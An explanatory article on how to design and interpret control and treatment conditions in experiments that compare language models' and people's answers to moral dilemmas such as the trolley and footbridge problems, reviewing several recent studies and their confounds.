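# Control and treatment conditions in experiments comparing AI and human answers to moral dilemmas

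## What is compared when models and people answer the same dilemmas?

A moral dilemma is a short scenario in which every choice breaks a moral rule or sacrifices something of value. Psychologists have long used these scenarios to study how people judge right and wrong. Researchers now also give them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the models' answers with those of human participants. Many of these studies are experiments, in which researchers write two or more versions of the procedure, called conditions, and check whether the answers differ between them. The treatment condition includes the change whose effect the researchers want to measure, and the control condition is the same except for that change.

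The best-known dilemmas belong to the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named. Two of its scenarios recur in experiments with models. In the switch dilemma (often called "the trolley dilemma"), a runaway vehicle is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander stands above the track next to a large person and can save the five by pushing him onto the rails, where his body would stop the vehicle. Researchers call the choice that saves the five the utilitarian answer. They use this label whatever the motive, even if someone pushes the person out of malice.

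People judge flipping the switch and pushing the large person differently, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses through a website and found that, averaged over countries, 81% of participants favoured flipping the switch and 51% favoured the push. Support was lower for the push in every country in the data. Awad and colleagues point to two differences that could explain this. The death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, whereas the large person's death is the means of saving them, and only the push requires personal force against someone. The 51% deserves some caution because the participants were volunteers, and of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves in a survey, three quarters were men and three quarters were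 under 32.

A model receives the same dilemma in a text prompt. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, has a footbridge prompt that describes the scene, offers action A (push) and action B (do not push), and asks for an action with a justification. The treatment version adds a ranked list of moral rules, including a ban on direct physical harm to humans and an instruction to minimise the number harmed, while the control version omits the list. These two versions test the list's effect on the model, but a comparison between models and people also requires human answers.

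### The four cells

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives the footbridge dilemma to a group of people and to one model. In the control condition, both get the plain scenario. The treatment adds a one-sentence instruction to consider how many people live and how many die under each choice. The figures below are invented.

| Share choosing to push (invented) | Control | Treatment | Change |
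|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Model | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Model minus people | 30 points | 40 points | 10 points |

Three quantities in this table are easy to confuse. The gap in level is the difference between the model and people within a single condition. In the control, it is 70 − 40 = 30 points. It shows whether this model chooses to push more often than these people do when given the same text, and does not measure the effect of the added sentence.

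The treatment effect is the difference between one group's answers in the two conditions, and it shows whether the sentence changes that group's answers. It is 50 − 40 = 10 points for people and 90 − 70 = 20 points for the model. Because each effect involves only one group, a researcher can measure the model's without recruiting any people.

Then there is the effect difference, the treatment effect in the model minus the treatment effect in people, which is 20 − 10 = 10 points. It answers whether the sentence moves the model's answers more than it moves people's. The same 10 points turn up along the bottom row, where the gap grows from 30 to 40, because the two routes are the same sum in a different order:

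(90 − 70) − (50 − 40) = (90 − 50) − (70 − 40) = 10.

(These are percentage points. On another scale, such as log-odds, the effect difference can change its size and even its sign.)

Knowing one of these quantities tells a reader very little about the others. A model that went from 40% in the control to 20% in the treatment would match people in the control but move in the opposite direction, for an effect difference of −30. A model that went from 80% to 90% would be 40 points above people in both conditions, but the sentence would have the same effect on it as on people. A researcher can therefore show that a model is "more utilitarian than people" with one column of the table, but needs all four cells to show that it is "more easily swayed than people."

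Published figures often cover only part of the table. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models agreed with a human vote on between 62% and 88% of dilemmas. Each model also agreed with itself on between 73% and 97% of dilemmas when the researchers compared a prompt that spelled out the consequences with one that did not. Agreement with the human vote compares levels, while self-agreement measures how often a model's answer stayed the same, which is different from a treatment effect. If a model switched from yes to no on 13 of 100 dilemmas and from no to yes on 13 others, its self-agreement would be 74% but its treatment effect would be zero. The human votes stay fixed while the models' prompt changes, so the comparison gives no treatment effect in people and therefore no effect difference.

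Each cell also depends on how researchers count refusals, which are responses that decline to choose any of the options. That decision can affect the result more than the treatment does. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-ran an earlier study and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the utilitarian answer to the original switch prompt in 14% of its responses, while another 69% were refusals or contained no clear answer. Counting only the clear answers raises the utilitarian share to about 45% (14 out of 31). *CORDA* counts every refusal as the outcome of doing nothing, which would make the whole 69% non-utilitarian answers. Awad and colleagues kept only participants who had answered all three of their scenarios. If the human and model figures follow different rules, the gap between them partly reflects the difference in rules.

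### What makes a difference an effect

The 10 points in people are an effect of the sentence only if the sentence produced them. Statisticians make this precise with potential outcomes, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives a clear account of the idea, which he credits mainly to Donald Rubin. Take a participant *u*. There are two answers to consider: Y(*u*, t), which *u* would give under the treatment, and Y(*u*, c), which *u* would give under the control. Write 1 for pushing and 0 for not pushing. The effect of the treatment on *u* is

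Y(*u*, t) − Y(*u*, c).

The effect of the extra sentence on a person *u* is 1 if it persuades them to push, −1 if it dissuades them from pushing, and 0 if they would answer the same way regardless. Holland's "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" is that nobody can observe both answers for the same *u*, because a person who has just read the dilemma with the extra sentence cannot also answer as someone who has read it without.

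Holland allows that asking the same person twice sometimes works. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on will conclude that the switch caused it. This conclusion assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark (temporal stability) and that its earlier darkness does not affect what happens now (causal transience). If the light had been flickering all evening, the conclusion would be much weaker. With moral dilemmas, the second assumption looks especially doubtful because people remember their earlier answer, many of them like to be consistent, and seeing both versions reveals what the researcher is testing.

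What an experimenter can get instead is an average over the whole population,

T = E[Y(*u*, t)] − E[Y(*u*, c)],

where E stands for the mean. Some participants show what people answer under the treatment, and others show what people answer under the control. For this to work the two groups must be alike in every respect that bears on the answer, and random assignment makes them alike apart from chance. Suppose that participants picked their own version instead, and that calculating types preferred the longer text. Say 55% of those types would push even without the extra sentence, against 35% of everyone else, and the sentence adds 10 points in either group. The researcher would then see 65% against 35% and report an effect of 30 points, of which 20 come from who chose which version. (These figures are invented too.)

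*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* randomly assigned 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States to different treatments in two experiments, one on time pressure and one on cognitive load. All participants answered the same four dilemmas, including the switch and the footbridge, in random order.

Even a well-run experiment doesn't show how each person was affected. The 10-point difference in the table could mean that the sentence persuaded 10% of people to push and dissuaded nobody, or that it persuaded 30% and dissuaded 20%, because both would produce the same four cells.

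With a language model the fundamental problem seems to go away. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a GPT model plays the respondents of an economic survey, makes this claim outright: the researcher can always observe the same simulated subject under any treatment state. The effect for subject *i* is then a plain subtraction,

τᵢ = g(1; xᵢ) − g(0; xᵢ),

where g is the model's output, 1 and 0 stand for treatment and control, and xᵢ holds the subject's demographic characteristics. There is something to this. A fresh conversation, if the provider has switched off any memory feature, carries no trace of the previous one, so a model can meet the transience assumption better than any person. Stability over time is less secure. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of the use of language models in psychology, warns that a provider may update a model between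 two waves of data collection without telling anyone, in which case the two conditions test two different systems.

A deeper problem is that g is usually not a function, because models generate their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random they are. Above a temperature of zero, the same prompt can yield "push" on one run and "do not push" on the next, where a run is one answer drawn from the model in a fresh conversation. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, therefore describes a model as a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt. If a model has answered prompt x, Beckers takes what it might have answered to prompt x* instead to be the distribution P(Y | X = x*), regardless of its answer to x. Researchers can estimate this distribution by running the model on x* many times, which is feasible when the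 only possible answers are yes and no.

So the treatment effect in a model is a difference between two distributions, and for a yes-or-no dilemma between two probabilities:

P(push | treatment prompt) − P(push | control prompt).

The 70% and 90% in the table might come from 70 and 90 "push" answers in 100 runs each. Further runs make the estimates of these two probabilities more precise for this one model, but they do not add participants.

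Not everyone accepts Beckers's reading. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, whose method he criticises, keep the random draws behind an output and work out what the same draws would have produced under the changed prompt. This method favours counterfactual answers close to the original and requires access to the model's sampling process, which most commercial providers do not give. The two approaches can give different results for an individual run, but the choice between them does not affect the four-cell table, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means however the runs are paired.

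### What a researcher can assign

Assignment is the rule that decides which person, model run or dilemma gets which condition. Researchers can assign the wording of a prompt, the order of the options and the language, but not whether a respondent is human. With many recent models, they can also assign the reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers.

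Holland bases his account of causes on this distinction. In his view, something can be a cause only if it could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He compares two explanations of a student's good exam result, that her teacher coached her and that she is a woman. The same student might have gone without coaching, so there is a second potential outcome to compare with the first. Her sex is an attribute, and changing it would change the unit under study, so the second explanation can only be a claim about an association across students. Holland and Rubin summarized this view in the motto "no causation without manipulation". Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, wonders whether researchers really follow it, and many do speak of the effects of sex or race. But the motto is a useful constraint on comparisons between people and machines, where researchers are strongly tempted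 to explain differences and have many possible explanations to choose from.

The 30-point gap in the control condition describes how this model and these people answered, but it does not estimate the effect of being a machine, because nobody can say what it would mean for this same model to have been a person answering the same prompt. The model and the people differ in many ways at once. The model was trained on a very large body of text, probably including discussions of the trolley problem, and then trained further on what human raters prefer. The people signed up for a study and have their own ages, countries and reasons for taking part. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap. A gap between two models is hard to interpret for the same reason, since models from different companies differ in size, training text and later training at once.

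The boundary between a treatment and an attribute depends on what a researcher can change. If a company took two copies of one model and gave only one of them an extra round of training, that training would be a treatment. Lin mentions ablation studies, in which researchers remove or alter a component of a model to see what it contributes. Temperature is a borderline case. It is a treatment for causal purposes because anyone with access to the setting can assign it at random, although Beckers's remark that different settings in effect make different models might suggest that it is an attribute.

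Assigning a variable doesn't isolate its effect if it always changes along with another variable. Lin describes a cultural psychology study by Li and Qi, who prompted a model in Chinese when it simulated Chinese subjects and in English when it simulated Americans. Readers can't tell whether nationality or language produced the differences in the answers. Li and Qi could have separated the two by testing each nationality in each language. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that even a variable assigned independently has to appear in some wording, so the 20 points in the invented table can strictly be attributed only to that sentence as written, not to "thinking about the numbers" in general.

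The effect difference combines both kinds of comparison. Random assignment supports the 10-point effect in people, and running the model under both prompts supports the 20-point effect in the model. But nobody assigned respondents to be human or machine. A researcher can therefore report that the sentence moved this model's answers twice as far as it moved these people's, but would need evidence beyond the table to say that this happened because the model is a machine.

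### Respondent, adviser or stand-in

The right human comparison depends on the model's role. The model can be a respondent that gives its own judgement, an adviser to a user who faces the choice, or a stand-in that predicts what people would say. A small change in the question can switch the model from one role to another.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much models' answers can depend on the question they are asked. Its prompts describe someone who witnesses a crime committed by a person ranging from a stranger to a family member. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people would report it, or whether they would report it themselves. The study ran each of its 1,296 prompts three times. When asked what is right, every model nearly always favoured reporting, with a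 median above 90%. When asked what people would do, the models predicted far less reporting, and less still when the culprit was close to the witness. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgements of what is right than to their predictions about people.

To find out whether these models resemble people, a researcher would have to specify which of the three answers to compare and collect human answers to the same question. To check the models' predictions of what people do, the study had four annotators judge 80 of the scenarios, but they judged whether the case *should* be reported. Their answers are evidence of what people think is right, so they cannot show whether the models predict behaviour accurately.

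The trolley studies also ask different questions. Awad and colleagues asked what "the man in blue" should do, which is a judgement about a third person. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* puts the participant at the wheel of the trolley and asks whether hitting the switch is morally right. *CORDA* places the model on the footbridge and asks for an action. If someone compared *CORDA*'s answers with the 51% from Awad and colleagues, both the question and the respondent would differ.

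When a chatbot user types "should I push him?", the fair human comparison is with people who are giving advice. Psychologists treat advising as a separate position. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* contrasts people who decide for themselves with people who act as moral advisers. It is also not obvious that an adviser should match the average person. A 30-point gap might be a fault in the advice or an improvement on what most people would say, and comparing the four cells cannot show which.

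When a model stands in for people, by contrast, the human answers are the target and any difference from them is an error. A team that used the invented model to forecast the effect of the extra sentence would predict 20 points, then find 10 when it ran the study with people. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) describes the record of such forecasts as encouraging but mixed. In one set of 70 American studies, the effects GPT-4 predicted correlated strongly with the real ones (0.85) but were too large. In a set of 11 behavioural economics experiments, the simulations reproduced only about half of the effects.

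Model outputs can also understate a treatment's effect on people. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used data from the Upworthy Research Archive and found that raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the human treatment effect. They stress that an experiment on model outputs estimates an effect on model outputs. Using that estimate for people requires further assumptions about how model outputs and human responses are related, and for a new treatment, researchers generally can't verify those assumptions without asking people.

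## What should differ between the control and the treatment?

The control and the treatment should differ only in what the conclusion is about, so the right control depends on the claim. In the invented footbridge experiment, the plain dilemma is the right control for a claim about the effect of the added sentence. It is not enough for a claim about the effect of thinking about numbers, because the sentence also lengthens the prompt and hints at what the researcher cares about.

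The extra length and the hint are confounds, meaning they vary along with the treatment and could produce the result by themselves. A treatment that changes several things at once is a bundled treatment. Researchers can measure its overall effect, but they can't tell which part caused it.

### Alone or in a group

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked whether models accept more harm for the greater good when they discuss a dilemma than when they consider it alone. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and five open-source models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ). In the control, called Solo, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for a better total outcome, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the treatment, called Group,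 two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and each copy then gave a final rating in private.

Because the ratings are ordered steps and not amounts, Keshmirian and colleagues estimated the shift on the log-odds scale. Pick any point *k* on the scale. Their regression has the form

log [P(rating > *k*) / P(rating ≤ *k*)] = β × Group − κₖ + dilemma terms,

where Group is 1 in the treatment and 0 in Solo, κₖ sets how common ratings above *k* are in Solo, and the dilemma terms allow for some dilemmas drawing higher ratings than others. The treatment effect is β. Pooled over all six models it was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.046. Since e to the power 0.31 is about 1.36, the odds of a rating above any given point were roughly 36% higher in Group. If 30% of Solo ratings were 5 or more (an invented figure), that would raise the share to about 37%.

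The shift occurred mainly in personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly, as on the footbridge. For these dilemmas, β was 0.594, which would raise the same 30% to 44%. Answers to impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch, did not change significantly. Groups of two and three both shifted on personal dilemmas and did not differ significantly from each other.

All six models shifted towards approval. The estimates, in log-odds, were 1.65 for Gemma 3, 1.23 for Qwen3, 0.80 for Llama 3.3, 0.69 for QwQ, 0.68 for Qwen2.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4.1, whose shift was significant only in groups of three. The direction is safer to rely on than the exact sizes, because log-odds from separate regressions need not average out to the pooled figure. In Solo, mean ratings for personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the scale's midpoint of 4, so a shift towards approval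 does not necessarily mean that a model approved.

The models no longer agree on a separate set of dilemmas that contrasts harmful acts with harmful omissions. For harmful acts, Qwen3's ratings rose in groups (1.59), while Qwen2.5's fell (−1.23). For harmful omissions, GPT-4.1's ratings fell sharply in groups (−1.92). So "models become more utilitarian in groups" is a fair summary for personal dilemmas but too broad for moral dilemmas in general.

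### What the Group condition changes

Keshmirian and colleagues print their prompts, so readers can compare the two conditions line by line. In both, the model has a name, uses the same seven-point scale and writes a detailed private argument before its final rating, but most of the rest differs. Keeping the argument private was a good choice, since models might otherwise give different ratings in the Group condition simply because they are writing for an audience.

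| | Solo | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Other speakers | None | One or two copies of the same model |
| Text before the final rating | The dilemma | The dilemma and the whole discussion |
| Ratings of the same case | One | One in each of six rounds, then a private one |
| Stated goal | Rate the decision | Reach a consensus on how acceptable the decision was |
| Changing one's mind | Not mentioned | Invited, if the arguments warrant it |

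In the one discussion printed in full, a parent must hand over one of two children to a doctor who performs fatal experiments, or else lose both. Two copies of a model exchange twelve long messages about it. Their approval ratings rise from 2 to 5 over the first four messages, reach 6 at the eighth and stay there, and their private ratings at the end are 7 and 6. The two copies may have persuaded each other, but a single model that kept rereading its own reasoning might have risen in the same way, since the later messages repeat whole passages from the earlier ones with small changes.

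Even with the differences bundled together, the comparison supports one conclusion, that these six models rated direct harm as more acceptable after the whole Group procedure than in a single answer alone. This result would be useful as it stands to a hospital that planned to let several copies of a model discuss cases until they agreed, because the hospital would be using much the same bundle.

We can't conclude from this that the presence of other speakers causes the shift, though most people would understand the paper's title that way. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If the consensus goal causes the shift, deleting a sentence from the prompt might be enough. If going over the case repeatedly causes it, a single model that reasons for longer could show the same shift. Human groups show a similar shift, but that can't establish what causes it in models.

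### Taking the bundle apart

Three further conditions would separate the effects of the discussion's parts. In the first, one model would reflect alone for six rounds and be invited to revise its opinion each time, so it would have the long text and the repeated passes but no partner. In the second, a model would rate the dilemma after reading a discussion it took no part in. In the third, the copies would hold their discussion as before, but under a prompt that doesn't mention consensus.

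With two of these conditions in place, the total shift splits into steps:

The difference between Group and Solo is the sum of three differences: Group minus discussion without the goal, discussion without the goal minus six rounds alone, and six rounds alone minus Solo.

Suppose the mean ratings, using invented numbers, were 2.8 in Solo, 3.2 after six rounds alone, 3.3 after a discussion without a consensus goal and 3.6 in Group. Of the 0.8 shift, the repeated rounds would account for 0.4, the partner for 0.1 and the consensus goal for 0.3. These shares depend on the order in which the changes are added. A consensus goal makes little sense for a model on its own, so the 0.3 is the goal's effect only within a discussion.

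The reading condition is unusually easy to build with models. A person who has taken part in a discussion remembers speaking and may feel committed to what they said, but a model's only record of the discussion is the transcript in its prompt. A copy that took part and a copy that only reads can therefore receive the same transcript. The two copies differ in whether their name matches one of the speakers and whether the prompt says they were part of the discussion.

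The Group condition also contains a partial control. The first speaker has a partner, a consensus goal and an invitation to revise, but no transcript yet. Comparing these opening ratings with Solo ratings would show how much the wording of the Group prompt alone changes the ratings.

The preprint reports none of the three separating conditions. In the abstract of the conference version, Keshmirian and colleagues mention prompts and combinations of agents that strengthen or weaken the shift. Their poster describes a "self-debate" experiment, in which a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. This is close to six rounds alone, and they ran it to test whether longer reflection was enough to produce the shift. The poster gives no estimate from this experiment.

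In their poster, Keshmirian and colleagues report a shift of 0.29 when a model talked with a copy of itself, −0.30 when it talked with a different model, and 1.40 for pairs of models of different sizes. In another experiment, they told some agents to reason deontologically, giving weight to duties and prohibitions whatever the consequences, and others to reason as utilitarians. Pairs of deontological agents became more utilitarian between the first round and their joint judgement (+0.377), while mixed pairs became less utilitarian (−0.323).

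Repetition alone is unlikely to explain these results, because all of the pairs involved repetition but the ratings moved in opposite directions. The results are still not a clean test, because agents with deontological instructions presumably start with low ratings and have more room to rise, and a different model has a different starting point as well as different arguments. The self-debate estimate would be more informative than any of these results.

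### Adding the name of a philosophy

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, came much closer to changing one thing at a time. They gave 27 trolley scenarios to 14 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, told the model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer yes (pull the lever) or no. The researchers added "guided by" and one of nine outlooks to the prompt in each treatment, and left the phrase out in the control. They collected one answer for each combination of model, scenario and condition, which gave 14 × 27 × 10 = 3,780 answers, or 378 per condition.

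| Guided by | Share of yes answers | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | +16 points |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | +14 |
| Altruism | 76% | +10 |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | +1 |
| Nothing (control) | 66% | |
| Deontology | 63% | −3 |
| Egoism | 61% | −5 |
| Safety first | 44% | −22 |
| Obedience to the law | 37% | −29 |
| Family loyalty | 31% | −35 |

The role, the scenarios and the answer format stay the same here, and no transcript, partner or repeated rating confounds the comparison. A reader can therefore attribute these changes to the added text with far more confidence than in the Group experiment.

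The effect of adding text is still not fully separated from the effect of what the text means. The control has no guide, so the 16 points for utilitarianism include any effect of having a guide at all. Comparing two outlooks with each other removes that effect, and utilitarianism is 19 points above deontology. In some conditions, the added text may also have been more than a name. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues refer to a one-sentence utilitarian slogan, a virtue template with several rules and a list of deontological rules. If the guides differed in this way, the differences between outlooks partly reflect length and detail.

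A larger problem is that telling a model to be guided by utilitarianism comes close to telling it which answer to give. The 16-point effect shows that the models know roughly what a utilitarian would do and follow the instruction to some extent, but it shows little about their judgement when nobody instructs them. The control figure of 66% isn't a neutral baseline either, because it comes from a model told to act as an ethics expert and answer "without evasion".

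The average share of yes answers can also make a strong treatment look weak, because a treatment may raise the share in some scenarios and lower it in others. Yes means "pull the lever", which is the utilitarian answer in the original switch dilemma but not in every scenario. In one of the 27 scenarios, the trolley rolls on forever, and it's hard to say what a utilitarian should do. Family loyalty had the lowest share of yes answers overall, at 31%, but in a scenario about saving a best friend at the expense of strangers its share was 81%, compared with 13% under fairness.

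Individual cells deserve even less weight, because each combination has only one answer, so an effect can't be told apart from random variation between runs. Some of the reported figures also conflict. In the main text, Ding and colleagues report that models accepted paying a bribe only under egoism and family loyalty, but the appendix gives 41% acceptance under utilitarianism.

The human answers are votes from an online trolley game. As in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, these votes stay the same whichever prompt the models get.

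### Dilemmas that should not respond

Some treatments can't be reduced to a small change. Switching a prompt from English to Hindi replaces every word in it, and probably also changes which parts of the training text the model draws on. Researchers can then use control scenarios, which are dilemmas that the treatment should leave alone if their explanation is right. They apply the same treatment to these dilemmas and check whether the effect goes away. (A control condition is different, because there the same dilemma appears without the treatment.)

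*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) used control scenarios to study the effect of prompt language. Models rate moral dilemmas somewhat differently in different languages, and Powdthavee proposed that institutions might be part of the reason. Where officials are often corrupt, people may write about bribery more forgivingly, and models trained on their texts may then judge it more forgivingly too. If so, language should matter more for dilemmas about bribes and tax evasion than for control dilemmas about, say, lying to a friend to get out of a party.

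The experiments covered nine languages, chosen to span a wide range of institutional quality, from Danish to Bengali. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated each decision from 1 to 5. For each dilemma, Powdthavee averaged the ratings within each language and then took the standard deviation of the nine averages, which would be zero if the average rating were the same in every language.

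The first experiment had 15 institutional dilemmas, with 29,675 ratings, and 9 control dilemmas, with 18,453. The standard deviation across languages averaged 0.188 for the institutional dilemmas and 0.200 for the controls, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .594). The ratings varied just as much when corruption had nothing to do with the case. Without the controls, someone could have mistaken the 0.188 for a sign that models absorb attitudes to corruption from each language.

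Powdthavee suspected that blunt wording had hidden the effect, because companies train models to respond uniformly to words associated with corruption. A second experiment therefore used two versions of each institutional dilemma. In both versions of a traffic stop, the driver pays the officer. In the explicit version, the driver knows that contesting a false charge rarely succeeds. In the ambiguous version, some people who contest one succeed and others don't, and the outcome in this case is unclear.

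| Dilemmas | Number | Ratings | Variation across languages, compared with the control dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15 | 16,194 | Greater (p = .007) |
| Explicit | 15 | 16,178 | No significant difference (p = .142) |
| Control | 9 | 9,718 | |

Powdthavee sees this as evidence that models carry traces of institutions from each language and that explicit wording suppresses them. But one result below the .05 threshold and one above it don't show that ambiguous and explicit dilemmas differ. That requires a direct comparison, which was Powdthavee's main preregistered test, and the difference was not significant (p = .086). The 42,090 ratings are also weaker evidence for this purpose than they sound, because the comparisons use only one standard deviation per dilemma, 39 in all.

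The ambiguous and control dilemmas differ in wording and translation as well as subject. The ambiguous ones contain added sentences about uncertainty, often including a reminder that the decision has serious consequences either way. Their rating question refers to "the decision described", while the question for the other dilemmas names the decision. Models also rated the ambiguous dilemmas only in direct translation, but rated the control dilemmas in both a direct and a more natural translation. Any of these differences could affect how much ratings vary between languages.

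The design lacks a fourth cell, with control dilemmas in ambiguous wording. In one of Powdthavee's controls, a person who doesn't feel like going to a friend's celebration pretends to be ill. An ambiguous version could add that some friends would mind the lie and others wouldn't, that it is unclear how this friend would react, and that the decision matters either way. If language made as much difference in such controls as in the ambiguous bribery dilemmas, uncertainty would be the more likely explanation. The explicit versions also state how badly the institution works, which leaves the model less to fill in. This could reduce the variation between languages even if training suppressed nothing.

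Control scenarios work only if the treatment doesn't affect answers to them. In another of Powdthavee's control scenarios, someone gets concert tickets through a friend at the venue while other people wait in line. In a third, an employee covers up a friend's mistake although the organisation's rules require disclosure. Both closely resemble the favouritism and rule-breaking in the institutional dilemmas. If attitudes to institutions also affect answers to the controls, comparing the two sets will make the effect look smaller than it is.

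Powdthavee also tested whether languages from places with very different institutions produced very different ratings. In the ambiguous dilemmas the correlation was weak and not significant (0.158, p = .206), and in the controls it was close to zero (−0.050), as it should be. Leaving out Chinese raised the correlation in the ambiguous dilemmas to 0.517 (p = .033), but Powdthavee decided to do this after seeing the data and treats the result as a hypothesis for a later study.

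### Did the model receive the treatment?

An experiment may find no effect because the treatment doesn't matter or because respondents didn't take it in. People skim instructions, and a model may ignore a phrase in a long prompt. A manipulation check tests whether respondents took in the treatment.

After the null result in the first experiment, Powdthavee checked whether the models responded to language at all. Ratings differed between the nine languages (p < .001), but language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in them. The check shows a small effect on the outcome, but because it relies on the same moral ratings as the main result, it can't separately show whether the models registered the treatment.

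Explanations offer a more independent view. In Ding and colleagues' study, the models' yes-or-no answers contradicted their own explanations in 14% of cases under deontology, compared with 8% in the control. The explanations suggest that some models used deontology in their reasoning and then answered against it, so the three-point drop in yes answers may understate how much attention they paid to it.

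A direct question is often the simplest check. With people, researchers usually have to ask it at the end, because an early question can reveal the study's purpose. With a model, they can present the same prompt in a new conversation and replace the moral question with a factual one, such as which philosophy should guide the answer or how many speakers were in the discussion. A correct reply shows that the information is easy to find in the prompt, but not that the model used it in any particular run.

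Keshmirian and colleagues asked 112 Americans to judge about 1% of the models' arguments on how utilitarian they were, and these judgements correlated at 0.58 with the models' own ratings. This correlation supports using the ratings as a measure of utilitarian reasoning, but it doesn't help to identify which part of the Group condition the models were responding to.

### Matching for length

Most treatments add text, and the added text can change a model's answers whatever it is about (even rewording meant to be neutral can do this). A length-matched control puts other text of the same length in the same place. For the footbridge dilemma, the treatment might be "Consider how many people live and how many die under each choice." The control could be "Consider how the weather looks and how many trees line the track." Both have twelve words, start with "Consider" and involve counting, but only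 the treatment mentions lives.

An odd remark about trees could itself change a model's answer, which would be another confound. It is therefore better to write several such sentences and check whether they give similar results. The experiment should also keep the dilemma with no added sentence. Comparing it with the matched control shows the effect of extra text, and comparing the matched control with the treatment shows the effect of mentioning lives.

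For the Group experiment, the equivalent control would be a conversation in which two copies of the model agree on something harmless, such as where to hold a meeting, before each rates the dilemma in private. The conversation would have the same number of messages as in the treatment, and they would be about as long. This would keep the long text, the partner and the pattern of agreement, but remove the moral arguments.

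Powdthavee's dilemmas could also be matched more closely in length. In English, the ambiguous traffic stop is about 100 words long and the explicit one about 80, while a control dilemma about a shared bonus is about 50.

Matching the control to the treatment would sometimes remove the difference under study. In a test of whether longer deliberation changes a model's answers, the extra text is the deliberation, so the control should be a single short answer.

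## How much of an effect comes from the wording of the prompt?

Even when the control and treatment are closely matched, a result may hold for only one wording of the prompt. Both conditions involve wording choices unrelated to the treatment, such as whether to describe the trolley problem or only name it. If the effect depends on those choices, a study that tests only one wording can't reveal it. One finding about reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before they answer, depended on wording in this way.

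### The utilitarian turn

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared two OpenAI models from 2024: o1-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o, which answers straight away. They sent each model two prompts 1,000 times. They began the switch dilemma prompt with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

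In the switch version of the trolley problem, o1-mini answered yes in 99.2% of runs and GPT-4o in 41.5%. In the footbridge version, the figures were 40.1% and 0%. Pfeffer and colleagues interpreted this as a systematic shift in ethical stance and asked whether more logical models might be more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic. They acknowledged that they hadn't varied the prompts.

Krügel and Uhl already had some reason to think that wording might matter. In December 2022, for *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, they and Andreas Ostermaier asked the newly released ChatGPT in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. (Some of that may have been random variation between runs.)

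Johannes Himmelreich repeated the 2025 study in March 2026 for *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich tested two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, alongside GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The 2025 pattern held with the original switch prompt and 1,000 runs per model. o3-mini answered yes in 100% of runs, o3 in 87% and GPT-4o in 30%. Himmelreich then ran four versions of the prompt 100 times each: the original, one that offered "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one that described the scenario instead of naming it, and one that replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to".

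| Yes answers (responses with no clear yes or no, where above 5%) | Original | Order reversed | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switch** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 14% (69%) | 14% (72%) | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% (14%) | 94% (6%) | 94% (6%) | 97% |
| **Footbridge** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
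| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 2% (86%) | 2% (52%) | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% (55%) | 6% (28%) | 43% (30%) | 9% |

The claim does not hold on the switch dilemma, where GPT-4o is far less utilitarian than the reasoning models under two of the wordings and just as utilitarian under the other two. A comparison with people would depend just as much on the wording. In the data from Awad and colleagues, 81% of participants favoured flipping the switch, so GPT-4o would be 67 percentage points below people with the original prompt and 19 points above them with the described one.

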